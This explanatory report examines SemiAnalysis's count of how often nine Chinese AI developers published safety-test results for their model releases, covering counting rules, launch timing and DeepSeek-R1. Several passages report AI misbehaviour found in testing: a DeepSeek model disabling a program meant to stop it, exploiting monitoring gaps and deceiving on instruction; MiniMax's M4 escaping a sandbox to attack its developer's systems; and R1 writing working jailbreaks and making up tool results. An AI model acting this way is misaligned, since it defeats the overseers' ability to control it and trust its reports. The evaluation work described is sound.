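# The SemiAnalysis count of published safety-test results for Chinese AI models

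## What SemiAnalysis reported and the terms needed to read it

On 8 October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, released a count of how often China's leading AI companies publish safety-test results for their models. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published test result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had such a result available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report on the count.

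A release here means one named model or version that a developer made available. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it includes far more than the few flagship systems that make the news. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813. For these, SemiAnalysis presumably found some statement about safety but no result for the model itself.

The researchers counted only published results. A company may have tested a model at length without publishing the results, and that model would still be one of the 813.

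### SemiAnalysis and the Reuters report

Dylan Patel has expanded SemiAnalysis from a one-man venture in 2020 and is still its chief executive and chief analyst, according to *Dylan Patel*, a page on the firm's website. The firm mainly covers chip factories, data centres and the supply chain that connects them, along with the AI models that run on this hardware. It lists three lines of work: a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers, data models for institutions, and consulting. Its customers are AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*.

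The newsletter mainly promotes the firm's other business. Most subscribers read it free, a minority pay $500 a year, and subscriptions bring in only a small part of the revenue, according to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, which draws on reporting by the technology outlet The Information. Nobody outside the firm can say for certain how large that revenue is. In an interview for Sequoia Capital, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the investor Shaun Maguire mentioned rumours of more than $100 million, which Patel neither confirmed nor denied. Patel also invests. Brown's profile for The Information, *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, describes him as combining media, technology and investing.

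SemiAnalysis has a view on China and sells data relevant to that view. In *No Red Flags*, a newsletter article of 4 December, Nanos, Patel, Sherman and five co-authors (2026) declared that "The Intelligence War has begun" between the United States and China. They estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and referred readers to the firm's paid chip model for details. All this has little bearing on whether a test result is on a company's website, which anyone can check. It matters more for what SemiAnalysis chose to count, and for the conclusion it presented with the count, that Beijing will not slow the development of the most advanced AI.

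Reuters reported the count on 9 October. ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian business news agency's digest of that story, gives SemiAnalysis's definition of disclosure as concrete results tied to a named model. The tests could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, how a model refuses requests, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions.

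The same digest compares Chinese developers with American companies. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model (one among the most generally capable of its time) with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish reports of such tests.

Some of the coverage ran under headlines that the count neither supports nor contradicts. The Russian digest's headline accused the Chinese companies of hiding the truth about their safety tests, which presumes that they ran tests. On the security news site SecurityLab, the headline of Antipov (2026), *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, made nearly the opposite claim, that China had thrown out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. Antipov's text is more careful and says that the absence of published results for 813 releases does not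 mean that the developers ran no internal checks.

### The nine companies

Four of the nine are large technology groups with businesses besides AI models. The other five are start-ups whose main business is developing them.

| Company | Kind | Main model family | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Technology group | Qwen | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Technology group | Doubao | Short video, including Douyin and TikTok |
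| Tencent | Technology group | Hunyuan | The messaging service WeChat, and games |
| Baidu | Technology group | ERNIE | Web search |
| DeepSeek | Start-up | DeepSeek (V and R series) | Based in Hangzhou |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Kimi | Based in Beijing |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Start-up | GLM | Based in Beijing |
| MiniMax | Start-up | MiniMax (M series) | Based in Shanghai |
| StepFun | Start-up | Step | Based in Shanghai |

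"Start-up" is a broad term here. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model led investors to sell Nvidia shares, causing the largest single-day loss any company had suffered in US stock market history, according to a brief on Chinese models by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reports that Z.AI had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its stock market value was $65 billion by 17 July 2026.

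The 3.6% figure pools all nine companies, so a company that releases many models affects it more than one that releases few, regardless of what either publishes about its best system.

### Safety evaluations, system cards and open weights

A safety evaluation tests whether a model produces harmful output, resists misuse, protects private information, refuses when it should, or has abilities that could do serious damage. These tests differ widely, most importantly in whether they measure what a model does or what it could do.

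A behavioural safety test measures how a model responds to harmful or sensitive requests. The evaluator sends the model a fixed list of prompts, records the answers, and has a person or another model grade them. For example, the list might include a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog and a question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. A good model refuses the first and answers the second. The test needs harmless prompts because a model that refused everything would get a perfect mark on the harmful ones but be useless.

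Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of this kind on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether users can get round a model's refusals with common tricks.

Tests like these have been available in China for some time. *Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, follows up on three safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by Chinese organisations. The benchmarking group SuperCLUE published its first in September 2023. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank with government ties, released the first results from its own in April 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University developed the third, Flames. A shortage of Chinese tests is therefore unlikely to explain why a Chinese model from 2025 or 2026 has no published behavioural result.

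A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give substantial help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In a typical cyber test, the evaluator puts the model in a closed practice network, gives it the tools an intruder would have, and records how far it gets towards breaking in. A model that refuses may still be able to do the task for a user who gets past its restrictions, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability.

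*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported evaluations of this sort on a range of Chinese and Western models. For each risk, the lab set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for danger it considered intolerable. None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

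A good result on one kind of test does little to predict a good result on the other. A model can be polite, discreet and quick to refuse, and still contain enough knowledge to help a determined attacker. SemiAnalysis's definition covers both kinds of test, so a release qualifies with a result on either toxic language or biological weapons. According to Antipov, four of the nine launch-time results dealt with behavioural safety and three with cyber or biological capabilities.

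Developers that publish such results often do so in a system card, a document that reports one model's tests, risks and safeguards. The technical report that many developers issue with a new model explains how they built it and how well it performs, and may or may not have a section on safety. SemiAnalysis's definition required only concrete results tied to a named model, not a system card.

Several of the nine companies also release models with open weights. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are prominent examples, and Stanford HAI calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global competition. Someone with modest skill and computing power can train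 such a model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Behavioural results for an open-weight model therefore describe the version the developer released, while dangerous-capability results come closer to describing what the model could do after other people alter it.

### Why people outside a company want the results

A developer knows what its own tests found, but everyone else has to trust its claim that a model is safe or find out for themselves.

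Businesses can use published results to choose which model to offer their customers. Artificial Analysis presents its index as an aid to users and decision-makers choosing a model. Businesses need to know which version a result applies to, because developers change the training between versions and last year's good score may not hold for this year's model. That is a fair reason for SemiAnalysis to have required results tied to a named model and excluded general assurances that a company takes safety seriously.

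Regulators and researchers can also check a published result by repeating the test. CAISI's assessment of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 is an example, though it covered general ability and not safety. CAISI compared its own test results with a specific claim by Z.AI, that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system at its release, but behind the leading American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. If a developer publishes nothing about safety, an outside tester can still measure the model but cannot tell whether the developer knew of a problem before the release.

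Third-party evaluation, meaning a test by an organisation other than the developer, can still reveal a lot. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model and found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. The group also found that the model could switch off a program meant to stop it, exploit blind spots in the monitoring, and follow instructions to deceive during long tasks. A company would want to know this before letting the model work unattended.

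*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes catastrophe from Chinese AI as nearly as worrying as catastrophe from American AI. It calls for Chinese companies to test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them. It says American companies already take such steps, which it calls "commendable but insufficient", and states without qualification that Chinese companies do not. Outsiders can see only that the Chinese companies have not documented such tests, and without documentation it is easy to conclude that they did not run any.

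Published results have limits because the developer picks the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. A good score on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a model is safe. A result is most useful when the developer also explains the method, so that others can repeat the test.

SemiAnalysis counted launch-time results separately because timing also matters. If a model runs only on its developer's own servers and a bad result comes to light a month after launch, the developer can still add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer can do much less. It can issue a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the first one can go on using it.

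## What counted as a release and what counted as a safety result

SemiAnalysis got 3.6% by dividing 31 by 857. Both numbers depend on its choices about when two models count as different releases and how much a developer must publish for it to count as a safety result. Applied to the same documents, most reasonable alternatives would leave the percentage at about 5% or less, but counting whole model families or companies could make it far higher.

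### How SemiAnalysis made the count

SemiAnalysis listed the nine companies' models, then searched the developers' material for safety evaluations of them. It applied a rule for what counted as a result, matched each qualifying result to a named model, and noted whether the developer had published the result by launch.

A result had to belong to a particular version of a model, as Antipov points out. If a developer reports only that "our models" refuse nearly all harmful requests, the statement doesn't count as a result for any of them, because nobody can tell which model it describes. If the technical report on a family of eight models gives safety scores only for the largest, only that model has a result. Separate scores for all eight would give each release a result, so the 31 releases need not correspond to 31 documents.

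The search is the hardest step for an outsider to judge, because China Economic Review, ПРАЙМ and Antipov give the totals and the requirement of a named model but not the websites or languages that SemiAnalysis searched. This matters because Chinese developers publish their documents in many places. A new model may come with a technical report, a code repository, a blog post, a WeChat announcement, and pages on Hugging Face (the American site where developers share open-weight models) and ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent. The Chinese and English texts may differ. An English-only search would probably work well for models that the developer wants foreigners to download, but badly for those it sells only to Chinese businesses.

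One remedy is to ask the developers. The AI Agent Index, an academic survey of AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, drew on correspondence with developers as well as public information, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The survey covered thirty agents, far fewer than the 857 releases in the SemiAnalysis count, but SemiAnalysis would have had to write to only nine companies.

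### What counted as a release

Alibaba alone accounts for 238 of the 857 releases (28%), because SemiAnalysis counted every size and every dated snapshot of Qwen separately.

Counting each size and snapshot of Qwen3 separately gives at least ten releases, though most people would remember them as one model. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters (weights). The smallest can run on a phone, and the largest needs a server with several expensive chips. In July, Alibaba added two updated versions of the largest model, both labeled 2507, one that answers at once and one that reasons first. The count of ten excludes the base versions Alibaba offered for most of the sizes, which lack the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

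A good argument for listing the sizes separately is that each is a different network with its own weights, and a small model that learned from a large one may have copied its refusals imperfectly. A behavioural safety test of the largest Qwen3 is therefore weak evidence about how the smallest responds to a harmful request.

The argument is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. The largest model in a family is usually the most capable. If it cannot give substantial help with a biological weapon, a model in the same family with a few percent of its parameters almost certainly cannot either. A developer with limited time would sensibly test only the largest model, but the count would then show one release with a result and seven without. For this kind of test, the count understates how much a reader can infer from the published result.

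Snapshots deserve separate entries because a model can change a lot even when only the date in its name changes. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 was simply called R1-0528. By the company's own figures, the model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 70% to 87.5%. Users could have learned little about the May version from a January safety result.

Previews are harder to classify. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, in November 2024 and the finished QwQ-32B the following March. A developer can fairly say that a preview is an experiment and that the safety report will come with the final version, but anyone could download the preview and keep it. SemiAnalysis counts models that a developer made available, which most naturally includes both. A developer that tests only finished models would then have results for at most one model in each pair.

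SemiAnalysis counts a model with several reasoning settings as one release. Willison (2026), for example, asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the earlier Kimi K3 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at three reasoning levels each (low, medium and max). These six configurations are two releases by SemiAnalysis's unit. Willison made the comparison in October, after the count's closing date, but the same question arises for any model with adjustable reasoning. A release can qualify with a safety test at one level, though its users may choose another. The result may depend on the level, since a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to recognise a harmful request and is also better at difficult tasks.

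Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance make models that generate images or video, and MiniMax makes models that generate speech. Testers can check these for harm, for example by asking for a sexual image of a real person or an imitation of someone's voice. An embedding model only turns a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with others, so there is much less to test. China Economic Review and ПРАЙМ both refer to the 857 as models without specifying a kind. If, say, a tenth of the list were tools with nothing to test, leaving them out would raise the figure to 4.0%.

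Open weights also let other companies release altered versions of a model. On 31 October, Interpretic AI, a company that alters open models, posted a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with its political censorship removed, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Another company, Hirundo, has released an altered version of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model. Neither version would belong in a count of Alibaba's releases, since Alibaba did not issue it.

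DeepSeek's R1 is the reverse case. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training existing Qwen models and Llama models (from the American company Meta) on R1's output. Other companies had done most of the training, but DeepSeek released the models under its own name. Under SemiAnalysis's unit of counting, they are DeepSeek's releases, and DeepSeek would have to publish safety results for them.

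The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of how much a company has built. A developer that publishes weights creates a new named file with each update, while one that offers its model only through its own app can update the model without changing its name, so the update never enters the list. Publishing weights thus lowers a company's score for publishing test results. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to treat the company figures as a ranking, which was necessary because the table included 238 releases from Alibaba.

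### What counted as a safety result

To qualify, a document had to contain a quantitative or substantive finding about a named model. A statement that the developer had "safety-trained" the model was not enough, because it doesn't show how the model behaved after the training.

As ПРАЙМ quotes it, the rule set no minimum for the number of prompts, the difficulty of the test or the detail of the method. A one-line score on an easy toxicity benchmark would qualify a release, as would a 200-page system card. The 31 releases therefore had at least some safety result, and at most 31 had a thorough safety report.

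SemiAnalysis sorted the releases into four classes.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim about safety, without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Safety information known only from press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

The two middle classes are surprisingly small, with 13 releases in all. SemiAnalysis found only ten models whose developers offered safety assurances that it rejected as too vague. For the great majority of releases, it found nothing from the developer about the model's safety, so a less strict rule would add few releases to the count.

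Antipov gives 813 as the number of releases without published test results. Strictly, the number is 826 (96.4%), because the 13 releases in the middle class also lack results.

Documents from after the closing date cannot affect the totals, but they help show where the rule is clear and where it leaves room for judgement. MiniMax's account of its new flagship, M4, is a difficult case. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports the company's statement that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no previously known public breaks. MiniMax also said that M4 had found and patched numerous serious flaws in open-source software, and had combined flaws to escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack the company's own systems. Ma gives no scores, but these are specific findings about one named model, and they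 concern the kind of ability that dangerous-capability evaluations test. They should qualify as substantive under the rule's wording.

There are three reasons to hesitate. First, MiniMax said the findings came from benchmark evaluations and from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. What engineers notice during training is informative, but it is not a test designed to measure a risk. Second, Ma's article is in the newspaper Global Times, and if MiniMax had told only the press, M4 would belong with the three releases known from press or investor accounts. Third, MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to certain Chinese research institutions. The findings may therefore describe a more capable model than the public version, in which case they do not match the release.

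According to Ma, DeepSeek recently published a systemic-risk policy on its website for assessing and reducing the dangers of powerful models, with stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. The policy could do more for safety than a dozen toxicity scores. It is also much easier to classify, because it is a set of rules for the whole company. Unless it also reports how a named model performed, it does not add to the count of 31 or move a DeepSeek release into the class of claims without figures.

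It is debatable whether a safety result counts if someone other than the model's developer published it. Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to political questions in Chinese, and Hirundo measured how the security of Qwen3-Coder's code changed with the client named in the developer's instructions. Both are concrete findings about named models, but Alibaba published neither, and SemiAnalysis set out to measure what developers disclose. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no response from the Qwen team and no replication by a third party. Interpretic AI and Hirundo also distribute altered versions of the models they criticise, so they have an interest in finding faults.

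The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has launched a 2026 round of safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If the academy published a score for a named model and the developer repeated it on the model's own page, the release ought to qualify, because the rule concerns what the developer disclosed, not who ran the test. A certificate without a score would fit better among the claims without figures. If only the academy published the score, the developer would not have disclosed anything. Counting such cases would measure how much the public knows about a model, which is reasonable but would favour famous models, since outsiders mostly test those.

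It is also unclear which results count as safety results. SemiAnalysis's definition includes how a model refuses requests, so a developer that published how reliably its model declines political questions would have published a safety result, though many readers outside China would call it a measure of censorship. ChinAI mentions a Peking study in which random garbled characters could set off endless reasoning, which an attacker could use to waste an operator's computing time. The study doesn't quite fit any of the test types SemiAnalysis lists, but the list begins with "including", so other types may qualify.

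The largest uncertainty probably concerns results that developers publish as advertising. A company may boast in a technical report about its model's score at finding software flaws, when the same score in a chapter on risks would be a dangerous-capability result. According to Antipov, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came closest to an evaluation of cyber or biological abilities. Counting every security benchmark, whatever the developer's reason for publishing it, might give more than 31 releases with results, while requiring the developer to discuss what the score meant for misuse might give fewer. A claim that a model is good at ordinary programming should not count under either approach, because nearly every technical report would then qualify.

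### How far the choices move the percentage

Readers can use the four classes to recalculate the figure under looser rules. Alibaba published safety results for 7 of its 238 releases, which shows how much one large company affects the figure.

| Choice | Releases counted as having results | Total releases | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's rule | 31 | 857 | 3.6% |
| Also accept claims without figures | 41 | 857 | 4.8% |
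| Also accept press and investor accounts | 44 | 857 | 5.1% |
| SemiAnalysis's rule, without Alibaba | 24 | 619 | 3.9% |
| SemiAnalysis's rule, Alibaba only | 7 | 238 | 2.9% |

Counting all the safety information that SemiAnalysis found, however slight, raises the overall rate by one and a half percentage points. The most obvious objection to the total is that it includes Alibaba's long list of variants. Alibaba's rate is lower than the combined rate of the other eight companies, but leaving it out raises the overall rate by less than a third of a point.

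Even if all 231 Alibaba releases without results were trivial variants that should never have been listed, removing them and keeping Alibaba's seven results would leave 31 of 626 releases with results, or 5.0%. A fairer count of Qwen sizes and snapshots could not raise the overall figure above that while the other eight companies' lists stayed the same, so the number of Qwen variants cannot explain why the figure is so low.

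Grouping every company's variants into families could have a much larger effect. For example, a hypothetical developer might release three model families in a year, each with one flagship, six smaller sizes and three dated snapshots, for a total of 30 releases. If it published safety results only for two of the flagships, it would have results for 2 of 30 releases (6.7%) but 2 of 3 families (67%).

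The better figure depends on what the reader wants to know. For a business about to install a particular small model, the lower figure is closer to its chances of finding a result for that model. A regulator checking whether the developer publishes tests of each new generation would learn more from the higher figure. Under the family count, though, a developer can publish one report, issue untested snapshots for a year, and still be counted as having published results for the family.

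A count by company is coarser still, because a company needs to meet the standard only once to pass. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that 3 of 7 companies (43%) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. That standard is more demanding than SemiAnalysis's, since a toxicity score would not have met it. If the standard were a single safety result, Alibaba would pass because of seven releases, and its 231 others would not affect the count.

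The AI Agent Index counted products. It found that the developers of 4 of its 30 agents (13%) had published a system card for the agent itself. Its standard was again higher, because it required a formal document rather than any concrete finding. But the researchers had picked agents they considered state of the art, which ruled out obscure snapshots of small models. The gap between the 13% and SemiAnalysis's 3.6% therefore reflects the two lists more than the companies.

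A shorter list of releases does not always produce a higher figure. SemiAnalysis's finding on frontier models excludes all the small variants, and the number of frontier models with public tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks is still zero. This is a separate measure from the low percentage for all releases, and the number of Qwen sizes does not affect it.

### The figure for reasoning models

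Antipov reports that 93% of releases of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had no published safety-test results. He calls this the most noticeable gap because, he says, these models are developing faster than the rest.

Developers disclosed safety results for reasoning models more often than for their other releases. If 93% of reasoning models lack results, compared with 96.4% of all releases, then about 7% have them, roughly twice the overall 3.6%. The 93% may instead refer to releases for which SemiAnalysis found nothing at all, but that share is also higher across all releases, at 94.9%.

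The gap between reasoning models and the rest is wider if more of the 857 releases are reasoning models. If there were 100, about 7 would have results, leaving 24 among the other 757 releases, or 3.2%. If there were 200, about 14 would have results, leaving 17 among the other 657, or 2.6%. In either case, the 7% is based on so few releases that a few more or fewer with results would change it noticeably.

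A different version of Antipov's concern still holds after the arithmetic. Reasoning models are often a developer's most capable systems, and more capable models can do more damage, so a reader might reasonably expect safety results for most of them. The rate for reasoning models is 7%, which is higher than the rate for the other releases but still very low for the models where a result would be most useful.

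The models' ages may explain part of the difference. Chinese companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, after OpenAI's o1 showed how well the approach worked, while the full list goes back to 2021. SuperCLUE published its first Chinese safety benchmark only in September 2023, so a developer that released a model in 2021 or 2022 had fewer ready-made tests to run and less reason to expect anyone to look for the results. If disclosure has become more common over time, any group of recent models will have a higher disclosure rate than the full list, whether or not they are reasoning models.

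Figures for each year would show whether the publication rate has changed, but China Economic Review, ПРАЙМ and Antipov report only the total for the whole period. That total would understate the rate for 2026 if developers had recently begun to publish more, and overstate it if a few early reports accounted for most of the 31. The figure for reasoning models is only weak evidence that developers now publish more, because these models are newer than the others but also more often flagships, and developers write longer reports about flagships.

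The category of reasoning models has no clear boundary. Alibaba gave the original Qwen3 models a switch that turns reasoning on or off, and K3.1 Pro has low, medium and max settings. A researcher could count all such models as reasoning models or only those that always reason before answering. The broader definition would add many small variants to the group. If most of those have no safety results, as seems likely, the 93% would rise towards the overall figure.

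### Missed and misclassified documents

SemiAnalysis set out to check every release by the nine companies, not a sample of them. The 3.6% figure therefore doesn't need the margin of error used in opinion polls, which reflects the chance that the people sampled differ from the population. The figure can still be wrong if the list of releases is incomplete or if the researchers missed or misjudged a document.

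A missed result makes the figure too low. Each additional release with a result adds 0.12 percentage points, so overlooking one post about one model barely changes the figure. Overlooking a report on a whole model family could change it more. If the report gave separate safety scores for eight sizes, the total would rise from 31 to 39 and the figure to 4.6%. Missed results are most likely to be in documents in Chinese, appendices of long technical reports, and launch pages from 2021 or 2022 that have since disappeared from the web.

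Missing some releases usually makes the share of models with published safety results too high, which makes the companies look better. The models a researcher is most likely to overlook are minor ones, and few of those probably have safety results. Adding 100 models without results to the count would lower the share to 3.2%.

Misclassification can raise or lower the figure. A generous reader might count "the model performed well in our red-team tests" (tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour) as a substantive finding, while a strict one might call it a claim without figures. Researchers who do this kind of work often have two people classify the same documents separately and then report how often they agreed. Disagreement over the ten releases with claims but no figures could change the total by about one percentage point at most. Some of the 31 results in the top class might also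 be misclassified, and if five turned out to be too thin to count, the figure would be 3.0%.

Publishing the full list of releases, with a link to the document behind each result, would let the companies correct it. A company that has published a safety result has good reason to correct a table that omits it. It would take many omissions to change the overall finding. If SemiAnalysis had found only half of the releases with results, the true number would be 62, or 7.2%. For the figure to reach 10%, SemiAnalysis would have to have missed results for 55 releases, nearly twice as many as it found.

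## Results published before launch and results published after it

Nine of the 31 releases with a safety result had it at launch, meaning that the developer published the result at or before the model's release. According to Antipov, SemiAnalysis found 16 later disclosures, which are results that first appeared after the release. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349.

Nine and 16 add up to 25, leaving six of the 31 unaccounted for. China Economic Review and ПРАЙМ give only the nine and the 31. Antipov also gives the 16 but doesn't mention the gap. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date some documents, since web pages often have no date, but this is a guess.

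| When the result appeared | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| At or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| After launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Not explained in the coverage | 6 | 0.7% |

If the six are releases with undated results, between nine and 15 releases (at most 1.8%) had results at launch. Either way, most of the results developers published were not available on the day the model came out.

### When a model counts as launched

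To sort results this way, a researcher needs a launch date for each model, and some models have more than one plausible date.

Previews are the easier case because SemiAnalysis counts a preview and the finished model as separate releases. Suppose a developer releases a preview in March and the finished model in June, along with a safety report on the finished model. The report is a launch-time disclosure for the finished model. If it also gives scores for the preview, it counts as a later disclosure for that release, published three months after the preview came out. Otherwise, the preview has no result.

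The launch date is harder to determine when a developer first offers a model through its own app and later publishes the weights. If the app opens in May, the safety results appear in June and the weights follow in July, the results come a month after the public can use the model and a month before anyone can download it. "Launch" most naturally means the first day the public could use the model, so these results would count as published after launch. But the developer cannot undo publishing the weights, so July is the better date for judging caution. The coverage does not state which date SemiAnalysis used. Staged releases make the choice harder still. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews.

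Technical reports often follow a model by a few days. Under a strict reading, a report published on Thursday about a model released on Monday is a later disclosure, though few customers would have decided anything in between. A researcher could reasonably allow a grace period for such reports. But the 16 delays had a median of 42 days, so at least eight of them lasted 42 days or longer, which a few days of editing would not explain. A one-month grace period could therefore move at most eight releases into the launch-time group, for a total of 17, or 2.0%.

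### What the nine launch-time documents contained

By Antipov's count, four of the nine documents covered behavioural safety and three covered cyber or biological abilities. The other two to five documents, depending on how many covered both, covered something else that SemiAnalysis accepted, perhaps privacy.

Antipov names only GLM-5.3 here, as the closest to a cyber or biological evaluation. "Closest" suggests that even the best of the three documents fell short of a full evaluation. Antipov does not say what was missing. It could have been a whole category of risk, a serious attempt to draw out the model's full ability, or an explanation of what score would have stopped the release.

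On launch day, a customer could have found results on how a new Chinese model handled harmful requests for about one release in 214, and results on its cyber or biological abilities for about one in 286. The counts behind these figures are so small that one overlooked document would change the first by a quarter or the second by a third. They are enough to show that launch-time results were rare, but not which kind of test Chinese developers prefer to publish.

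### Why the date matters

A test can affect the decision to release a model only if someone runs it before the release. If the developer finds a serious problem in time, it can delay the release, train the model further or offer a restricted version. This matters most for open weights, which the developer cannot take back once they are published.

This is an argument for testing early rather than publishing early. A developer could run every test before launch, act on the results and publish them two months later, and its decision would be just as well informed as if it had published at once. But publishing the results on the day of release proves that the developer had run the tests by then. When results appear 42 days later, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the tests came before or after the release.

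Early publication also helps people decide whether to use or offer a new model. A cloud company may have to choose within days whether to offer it to customers, and a business may build a product on it in the first week. A result published on launch day is useful to them, but it is too late for an outsider who wants to persuade the developer not to release the model. SemiAnalysis's "at or before launch" category combines launch-day results with earlier ones, and it is unclear from the coverage whether any of the nine were published before launch day.

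Later results are still useful. People use a model for months or years, and a company that learns in the second month that a model is easy to jailbreak can add a filter or switch to another model. Researchers can compare the result with their own measurements. A later report may also be better, because careful testing takes time and a developer in a hurry to launch may run only quick tests. SemiAnalysis's rule would put a toxicity score published on launch day in the launch-time group and a thorough report published six weeks later in the post-launch group, so a reader who cared only about the 1.1% would rank the toxicity score higher.

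The two figures probably measure different things. The launch-time figure shows how often outsiders could have checked a model's safety before they began to use it, while the total shows how often they could check it at any point.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 and its weights on 20 January 2025. The model's safety results appeared 240 days later, on 17 September, in the supplement to a *Nature* paper on how the company trained it, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The supplement's safety report gives results on public and in-house benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreak attacks.

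Guo and colleagues rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior when combined with DeepSeek's "risk control system", a separate protective layer around the model. They acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that anyone could weaken a public model's protections by training it further.

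The moderate rating was the relevant one for people who had downloaded the weights, unless they had built their own protective layer. DeepSeek advised them to build one, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The advice was sound but would have been more useful in January, when developers around the world were putting R1 into their products. By September DeepSeek had also released R1-0528, its May update, and a result for the original R1 does not count as a result for the update.

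Outside researchers published results sooner. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) on 5 March, 44 days after the release. It tested R1 on 76 tasks that the model had to carry out on its own, mainly covering cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering and the ability to copy itself and adapt. METR estimated that R1 had an even chance of completing a task that took human experts 35 minutes. It also found that R1 sometimes struggled to call software tools correctly and made up the results.

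In April, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of how the model reasons, reported that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests. The researchers also had R1 write jailbreak prompts, which worked against R1 itself and two smaller models, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers saw some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model, which raised the possibility that training R1 to reason had made it less safe.

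A careful user could therefore have learned a good deal about R1's weaknesses by the spring of 2025, though none of it from DeepSeek's own safety report. The outside findings do not directly contradict DeepSeek's later rating of "moderate", which was relative to other leading models. A model can answer many harmful requests and still be about average. But DeepSeek's report gave readers the developer's own figures for that comparison, and it covered the protective layer as well as the bare model.

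Under SemiAnalysis's rule, R1 should be one of the 16 later disclosures, but this is an inference because the coverage does not list them. R1's delay of 240 days is well above the median but more than three months shorter than the longest.

R1 also shows how easily a researcher could get the date wrong. DeepSeek first posted the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in January 2025, within days of releasing the model. That version had no safety report. DeepSeek added material on safety in response to comments from Nature's reviewers, and the current version has the same safety statement as the Nature paper and points to the same kind of safety report. Anyone who combined the current text with the original date would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had published safety results almost at launch. Developers can edit a model's web page in the same way, so a researcher has to check earlier versions or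 archived copies to know what was there on launch day.

One argument for late publication is that it let reviewers ask for more about safety than DeepSeek had offered, and DeepSeek supplied it. Reviewers would have no such chance with a document that the company wrote alone and posted with the model.

### Models released shortly before the count closed

By 15 September 2026, the last release date in the count, developers had had 20 months to publish results after launch for a model released in January 2025, but only two weeks for one released on 1 September 2026. If the results for the September model came after the median delay of 42 days, they would appear in mid-October, and the count would record the model as having no results. The same applies to any model released after 4 August whose results took the median time or longer.

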